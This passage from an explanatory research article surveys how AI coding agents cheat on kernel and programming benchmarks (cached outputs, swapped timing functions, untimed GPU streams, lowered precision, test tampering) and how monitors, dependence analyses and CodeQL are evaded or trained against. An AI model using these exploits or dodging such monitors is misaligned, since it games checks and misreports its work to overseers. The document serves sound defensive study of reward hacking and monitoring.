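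A second rule covers that gap. Apart from its kernels, the main function may call only listed utilities that allocate memory or change an array's shape, and the check rejects PyTorch's heavy operations anywhere in the chain of calls. An agent then gains nothing from a no-op kernel, because it can't call PyTorch to do the real work. The list probably prevents more cheating than the placeholder rule does, though there are no published detection rates to compare.

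A kernel in a branch that never executes is easier to catch by running the code. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) records every Triton kernel that launches, and marks a submission as incorrect if it launches none in either training or evaluation mode. The check was added because a model had read PyTorch's `self.training` flag and skipped its own kernel depending on the mode, much as other agents branch on whether a test is running. An identity kernel would also pass this check, because it runs.

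Simple structural rules remain in use with current models. In November 2026, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, tested agents based on models including OpenAI's gpt-6-sol. Before compiling a submission, they parse it and reject it if it does any of the following:

- defines no CUDA kernel
- leaves every operation to a library
- alters the timing functions, the reference or the evaluation code
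- changes its inputs
- moves work to background threads, or to a queue that the timer doesn't wait for

Dummy and identity kernels appear only in the written instructions to the agent, which Tam and colleagues say they do not treat as enforcement.

### Cached outputs and altered timing

Other cheats launch a real kernel and then falsify its speed. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, give the best frequencies. They ran kernel-writing agents on NVIDIA's benchmark of 235 problems and rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, as reward hacking. The four most common kinds were:

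| Exploit | Submissions | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Computing with less precise numbers than the task requires | 259 (6.4%) | Stricter limits on numerical error |
| Replacing a timing function | 134 (3.3%) | Comparing the functions' memory addresses before and after the run |
| Moving work to a stream (a queue of GPU work) that the timer doesn't watch | 100 (2.5%) | Banning extra streams |
| Returning a cached output | 67 (1.6%) | Copying the inputs to new addresses before each timed run |

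The cached outputs fit one of the dependence patterns, an answer that depends on earlier calls. The agent's code stores the answer it computes during the correctness check and returns it in the timed runs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, show the core of such a cheat:

```
cache_key = x.data_ptr()
if cache_key in self.cache:
    return self.cache[cache_key]
```

The function `data_ptr()` returns the input's memory address, so on later runs the result depends on that address, not on the input's values. A dependence graph would show this. SOL-ExecBench prevents this cheat without one by moving the data 256 bytes before every run, so the lookup fails and the kernel has to compute the result. The benchmark also tests correctness several times with random inputs and has a language model check the code for subtler caching.

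The most common exploit, accounting for 44% of the rejected submissions, is to calculate in 16-bit numbers and convert the result to 32 bits. A kernel that does this has no distinctive dependences, because its data flows from input to output as it would in a legitimate kernel. The practice isn't always cheating, since Lin and colleagues allow lower precision if the result stays within tight error limits.

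In another case, even running the kernel once would have been misleading. An agent used a CUDA graph, which records a series of GPU operations and replays them. Its kernel ran on a different stream from the one being recorded, so the recording pass produced the right output but the recording was empty. The timed replays did nothing and finished almost instantly, even though the kernel was reachable, it had run, and its result had reached the output.

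The part of Lin and colleagues' system that they call static analysis is done by a language model reading the code. They don't separate its detections from those of the run-time checks. They also don't report how many rejections were mistaken, so 14.5% is the rate of all rejections, not of confirmed cheating. Their ban on extra streams rules out some legitimate optimisations, which they accept because large kernels gain little from using several streams.

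Fixing the grader can be simpler than looking for the exploit. In the first version of CUDA-L1's training, 82 of 250 generated kernels (32.8%) ran work on extra streams that the timer didn't wait for, which produced a false 18-fold overall speedup. Li and colleagues changed the timer to wait for every stream. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) measures each kernel inside a complete AI framework, where the kernel can't raise its score by modifying the evaluation tools.

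Few cheats seem to get past sound tests. *KernelBench-Verified* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to review 453 kernels that had passed hidden correctness tests and beaten a corrected speed baseline. The review confirmed six cheats (1.3%), though the models may have missed others.

### Why the rule is available here

In kernel tasks, a monitor can check for a required data flow instead of searching for suspicious ones. One version would require every path of data dependences from the input to the output to pass through a custom kernel and avoid any library operation that does the same job. This would catch all six of Makora's cheats whenever a library does the real computing. It would also flag a legitimate kernel that falls back on PyTorch for unusual input sizes.

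*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) enforces a rule of this kind at run time for Huawei's chips. Speed makes up half of the score, and a submission gets credit for it only if the evaluator can attribute the measured work to the submitted kernel. Precompiled programs are still a problem, because a reader can't inspect their contents and a source-code graph doesn't show them. Lin and colleagues found agents hiding machine code in text strings for this reason. Gao and colleagues leave precompiled programs to human reviewers.

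The data flow that a check should require depends on the task's rules, which differ between projects. SOL-ExecBench accepts solutions built on cuBLAS and cuDNN, NVIDIA's libraries of ready-made operations. CANN Bench forbids passing the task to an installed kernel that already does it. Tam and colleagues ask for one complete operation in a custom kernel, so they might accept a submission that left a convolution to PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues would count that submission as cheating, though its dependence graph would be the same under any of these rules.

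Some correct kernels also do far less work than the reference. Tam and colleagues excluded three KernelBench problems whose right answer is always zero, or too close to zero for the test to tell. A kernel can solve these without reading its input, so its output would have no data dependence on it. They excluded another eight because algebra removes most of the computation. In one, the reference multiplies an input *x* by a weight matrix with rows *W*₁, *W*₂, … and adds up the results. Adding the rows first gives the same answer:

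*x*·*W*₁ + *x*·*W*₂ + … = *x*·(*W*₁ + *W*₂ + …)

The expensive matrix multiplication is gone, and a rule that required one would reject a perfectly good solution.

Ordinary software tasks seldom come with a required data flow. A developer who reports a bug usually doesn't know which function should produce the corrected value, and may not mind if the agent calls a library. Requiring the answer to depend on the input wouldn't help with `is_prime`, because the special case for 7 would pass if control dependences counted, and legitimate code would fail if they didn't.

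A few tasks imply a rule, such as that a reported count must depend on the records being counted, or that a compiler must be written without using an existing one. Even then, the submission may not contain the forbidden step, as with Codex's lookup table of another compiler's saved outputs.

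## Whether the patterns survive rewriting and training

A dependence pattern that catches a cheat may miss the same cheat written another way. This is more likely when the detector affects the agent's training. Makora, for example, gives no reward to kernels that fail its reachability check, so the model gains from any cheat that passes.

### What no analysis can decide

Weiser's proof that no algorithm can find the smallest slice of every program reflects a broader limit. *The Verification Horizon* cites Rice's theorem to support its view that no check on code can be perfect. By this theorem, if a property depends only on what a program does, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem applies to giving a wrong answer for the input 7, but not to containing the number 7, which depends on the program's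 text.

Any tool that always gives an answer will therefore sometimes report a flow that can't happen or miss one that can. A taint analysis is called sound if it never misses a flow, which it achieves by reporting every flow that might exist. According to *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds, 2026), a sound analysis is useful only if it also raises few false alarms and finishes in a reasonable time. Even a "hello world" program in Java can depend on 3,000 classes. *Reinforcement Learning for Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) lists high false-positive rates among the widely recognised limits of static tools.

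To save time, many tools rely on short summaries of how data passes through each library function instead of analysing the library code. Kishor and colleagues had a language model write 97 summaries for Go code, and proved them sound for 93% of the methods covered. But their proofs ignore flows through conditions. In their main example, a function returns an error if a request is empty, and the analysis concludes that no data from the request reaches the returned value. A branch on `PYTEST_CURRENT_TEST` also influences an answer through a condition. Following conditions would produce many more reports, because most results in a program depend on some earlier condition.

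The proofs also assume that programs don't use reflection, which lets a program inspect or change its own parts while it runs. Python programs do this often. One line can replace a function:

```
primes.has_divisor = other_function
```

Once `primes.has_divisor` is replaced, every later call to it runs different code, although the call and the original definition look the same. Test suites replace functions this way for good reasons, but o3 also did it to METR's evaluation function. A static tool can assume that any call might run any function, which adds a huge number of false edges, or it can ignore some replacements and miss real flows.

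### CodeQL after small rewrites

In *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, Cao, Ding and Xu (2026) measured how often CodeQL, the analyser that powers GitHub's code scanning, misses dangerous flows after the code is rewritten. They began with 172 flows that CodeQL correctly reports in real JavaScript packages. For each flow, Claude Opus 4.7 saw CodeQL's alert but none of its internal rules, and made three separate attempts to rewrite one function so that the alert disappeared, the vulnerability remained and the change looked like routine maintenance. The researchers checked by hand that the dangerous flow was still there.

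CodeQL stopped reporting 26.2% of the flows after at least one of the three rewrites. The figure was 13.6% with one rewrite and 21.1% with two, so more rewrites would probably have hidden more flows. Each hidden flow cost about $0.51 in model use.

The same model also refactored the same functions without being shown the alert or told about the vulnerability. CodeQL still reported the flow after all 516 of these rewrites, although they changed a median of 14 lines, compared with 3 for the rewrites that hid a flow. The missed flows therefore resulted from edits aimed at the alert, not from ordinary refactoring by this model.

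Nearly all of the losses happened at library calls:

| Where CodeQL lost the flow | Rewrites |
|---|---|
| In a library function that CodeQL already has a summary for | 64 |
| In a library function with no summary | 3 |
| In its core analysis of the language | 3 |

The summaries covered some uses of a function and not others. A newer release of CodeQL missed all 70 as well.

ODGen, a second flow-tracking analyser, has an independent design. It had detected the original vulnerability for 43 of the 70 rewrites, but missed 32 of those 43 (74%) after the rewrite. It also missed 24% of the rewrites that CodeQL still caught, so some of its misses reflect a general weakness. A third tool matches suspicious text without tracking flows. All three tools missed 16 of the 30 rewrites on which they could be compared.

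These results concern JavaScript and mostly one type of vulnerability, so the 26.2% doesn't transfer directly to test cheating, but where the losses occurred may be more informative. CodeQL's analysis rarely failed on plain code, and the special case for 7 is a comparison and a return, with no library call. Code that reads answers from a test file has to open and parse the file, usually through library functions, so a tool looking for that flow would depend more on its summaries of those functions.

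The study's results are also a reason for developers not to show an agent the alerts from its monitor. An agent that can rerun the monitor until the alert disappears is in much the same position as the model in this experiment, but has more attempts.

### Training against a monitor

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to avoid a monitor even if the agent never sees the monitor's alerts. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on programming puzzles with a loophole that let a solution define its own version of the function that ran the tests. They repeated each experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time. The monitors were a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal states, and a larger language model that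 judged the response.

When training simply subtracted points for flagged solutions, most runs still ended in cheating. Models trained against the judge ended up slightly better at solving problems honestly than before training, and those trained against the probe slightly worse. Both did far worse than models trained with the loophole closed.

The researchers then simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or beat real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. A real monitor tends to repeat the same mistake, which gives a model a pattern to learn that random mistakes lack. Among the simulated monitors, higher accuracy led to less cheating and better coding.

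The rewards explain why accuracy matters even if a model can't learn the monitor's mistakes. A solution earned 3 points for passing and 0.5 for compiling. With a penalty of 3 points, a 90% accurate monitor and honest attempts that succeed 35% of the time, the average rewards are:

cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

If the monitor were 70% accurate, cheating would earn 1.4 and an honest attempt 0.65. The two would earn the same at about 82% accuracy. Task difficulty also matters. If honest attempts succeeded only 20% of the time, roughly the model's rate before training, they would earn 0.8 even with the 90% accurate monitor, no more than cheating.

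Filtering, an alternative to penalties, drops flagged attempts from training so that the model learns nothing from them. With the probe, filtering stopped the model from shifting its internal states to avoid detection, but in some runs the model still learned cheats that the probe had missed from the start. With the judge, filtering did not help. Larger penalties reduced cheating more than smaller ones, but they also created more pressure to evade the probe. In 40% of the runs with the heaviest penalty, which grew with the monitor's suspicion score, the model ended up giving only wrong answers.

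The judge's failures matter most for the comparison with dependence patterns. Without a monitor, 5% of cheating solutions had an explanation after the code, compared with 29% in runs trained against the judge. In the three runs the researchers examined most closely, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in that training fell by 30% to 34% on the same solutions. Replacing one judge with another would therefore have helped little, although stronger judges were generally more robust during training.

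Explanations don't affect a dependence graph, so in this environment it would still show the grader calling a test function that the solution had defined. That is a reason to expect a graph to hold up better, but Wong and colleagues didn't test one. They also used a single small model, and each of their environments had one known loophole.

### HackTrace

In *hacktrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues come closer to testing whether structural evidence survives training. They collected 173,561 sessions in which Qwen3-8B tried to solve programming-contest problems in up to three turns. The model could edit the tests in some sessions but only its solution in others. They labelled most sessions with GPT-5.4 and the rest with simple rules. A human reviewer agreed with 97% of the final labels in a sample of 305.

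The HackTrace monitor uses internal states that the model has already computed, so it doesn't need to run a language model again. The best version also uses 22 simple features of the finished files, such as whether expected outputs from the tests appear in the solution. That version caught 99% of the cheating with a 1% false-alarm rate. If 1% of submissions involved cheating, about half of its alarms would be correct.

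The sessions aren't typical, because the prompts told the model to pass by any means necessary. When the researchers removed the encouragement to cheat and kept the tests read-only, cheating fell from 22% of sessions to 0.9%. Versions of the monitor that used only internal states caught 73% to 86% of the 37 remaining cheats and flagged at most 0.3% of honest sessions.

#### Labelling failed attempts

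An agent may delete one failing test while another still fails. If the labels count only successful cheats, this session becomes an example of honest work, and a monitor trained on it learns to miss this kind of tampering.

Jiang and colleagues found that the choice of training labels had a large effect when agents could edit tests. Monitors trained only on successful cheats scored 0.13 to 0.65 at ranking attempted cheats above honest work on the same problem (guessing scores 0.5). Monitors trained on all attempted cheats mostly scored above 0.96. The difference was much smaller when tests were read-only, and some monitors did equally well with either set of labels.

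The same choice affects the formal pattern for hard-coded answers. Its first condition requires the function to return the answer the test expects, so the pattern misses a special case with a mistake in it. Without that condition, the pattern would also catch failed attempts. This would matter during training, because an agent that isn't penalized for failed cheats can keep trying until one works.

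#### Using the monitor as a penalty

The researchers next trained Qwen3-8B with read-only tests, so all the cheating had to be inside the solution. A solution's reward was:

reward = *R* − *λψ*

*R* is 1 if the solution passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, *ψ* is the monitor's suspicion score from 0 to 1, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. With no penalty, 82–91% of passing solutions were cheats. HackTrace with *λ* at 2 or 10 reduced that share to 1–5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%.

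With a small penalty, cheating could still receive more reward than failing honestly, even when the monitor detected it. With *λ* at 0.5, HackTrace gave cheating solutions an average suspicion of 0.88, so their average reward was 0.56, compared with about −0.08 for a failed honest attempt. In those runs, 81% of passing solutions were cheats.

Jiang and colleagues also trained against other detectors, with *λ* at 10. The table gives the share of passing solutions that were cheats on problems outside the training set:

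| Evidence used for the penalty | Cheats, steps 20–120 | Cheats, steps 140–240 | Honest passes per attempt, steps 140–240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackTrace's internal states | 1.5% | 0.5% | 24.5% |
| 22 features of the code and tests | 2.5% | 1.2% | 33.3% |
| 7 features of the solution only | 10.5% | 4.7% | 32.4% |
| Words in the code and comments | 4.7% | 19.8% | 14.6% |

The word-based detector worked well at first because cheating solutions often had comments describing the shortcut. In a set of sessions with read-only tests, 93% of the cheats had such a comment. During training, the model largely stopped writing these comments but kept cheating, and by step 240 the detector ranked cheats below honest solutions. The 22-feature detector still ranked cheats above honest solutions, because an expected answer stays in the code even when the comment is gone.

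This is the best measurement so far of how well structure outlasts wording, but it is less decisive than it appears in the table. The failures of word-based detection were concentrated in a few runs, and the 95% interval for the 19.8% figure extends from 0.5% to 47.6%. In this experiment, the two structural detectors differed only in how they weighted the same seven features, because the other 15 describe changes to the tests, which couldn't change. Chance could explain the gap between the two detectors.

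Those seven features aren't a dependence graph either. They record whether test inputs and outputs appear in the code, whether the program reads its input, how many fixed values it prints, how many branches and comparisons with fixed values it contains, and how long it is. Whether a program reads its input is a crude measure of whether its answer depends on that input. A data-dependence check would catch a program that reads its input, ignores it and prints a stored answer, but this feature would not.

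False alarms can do damage during training that they wouldn't do in an ordinary review. One of the other monitors read the model's internal states while it answered an extra question about honesty. An early version rated honest solutions as so suspicious that passing no longer earned a net reward. By step 360, about 90% of the model's final solution files were empty, compared with about 20% under HackTrace. Retraining that monitor on better labels avoided the collapse. A dependence monitor that flagged honest code, such as the special case for 2, could cause a similar problem.

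### What a cheat can't remove

Supporters of tracing argue that an agent can reword a cheat freely, but the code must still connect the test's answer to the output. In the example where the test is wrong about 7, part of this follows from logic. A function that is right about every other number but wrong about 7 has to treat 7 differently, so its answer must depend on the input in some way, even if the agent renames variables and deletes comments.

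An honest `is_prime` depends on its input, as does one that special-cases the tests. The dependences in the special-cased version are arranged distinctively, but an agent can change the arrangement and keep the result, for example by using the condition `x % 7 == 0`. The link back to the test is even weaker, because an agent can read the expected answer and type it into the solution. The edge from test to solution then runs through the agent's context and is only inferred.

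The argument is stronger for grader tampering, because every successful case must contain a path from something the agent controls to the verdict. But the agent can choose among paths, and a tool has to cover whichever one the agent uses. Some of these paths have run through services outside the task's files.

Experiments have tested only parts of this argument, namely whether data-flow detection survives rewriting and whether a few structural features survive training. None of these studies trained an agent against a monitor that traces dependences to find test cheating. Makora trained against its reachability check, but that check follows only names.

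The closest training experiment targeted security flaws. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes REAL, a system that rewards a model when a static analyser finds no problem in its code. For security, the analyser mostly checks for flows from untrusted input to dangerous operations, such as a database query built from a user's text. In early experiments with this reward alone, the model learned to submit empty code or only comments, which contain no dangerous flows. REAL therefore averages the analyser's reward with the share of unit tests passed. A penalty for test cheating would need a similar balance, because an empty solution contains no special case.

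When trained with both rewards, REAL's 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models produced more code that worked and had no reported flaws than the alternatives did. But the researchers measured security with the same kind of detector they had used for training, so a model that had learned to hide unsafe queries from the detector would get the same security score as one that had learned to write safe queries.
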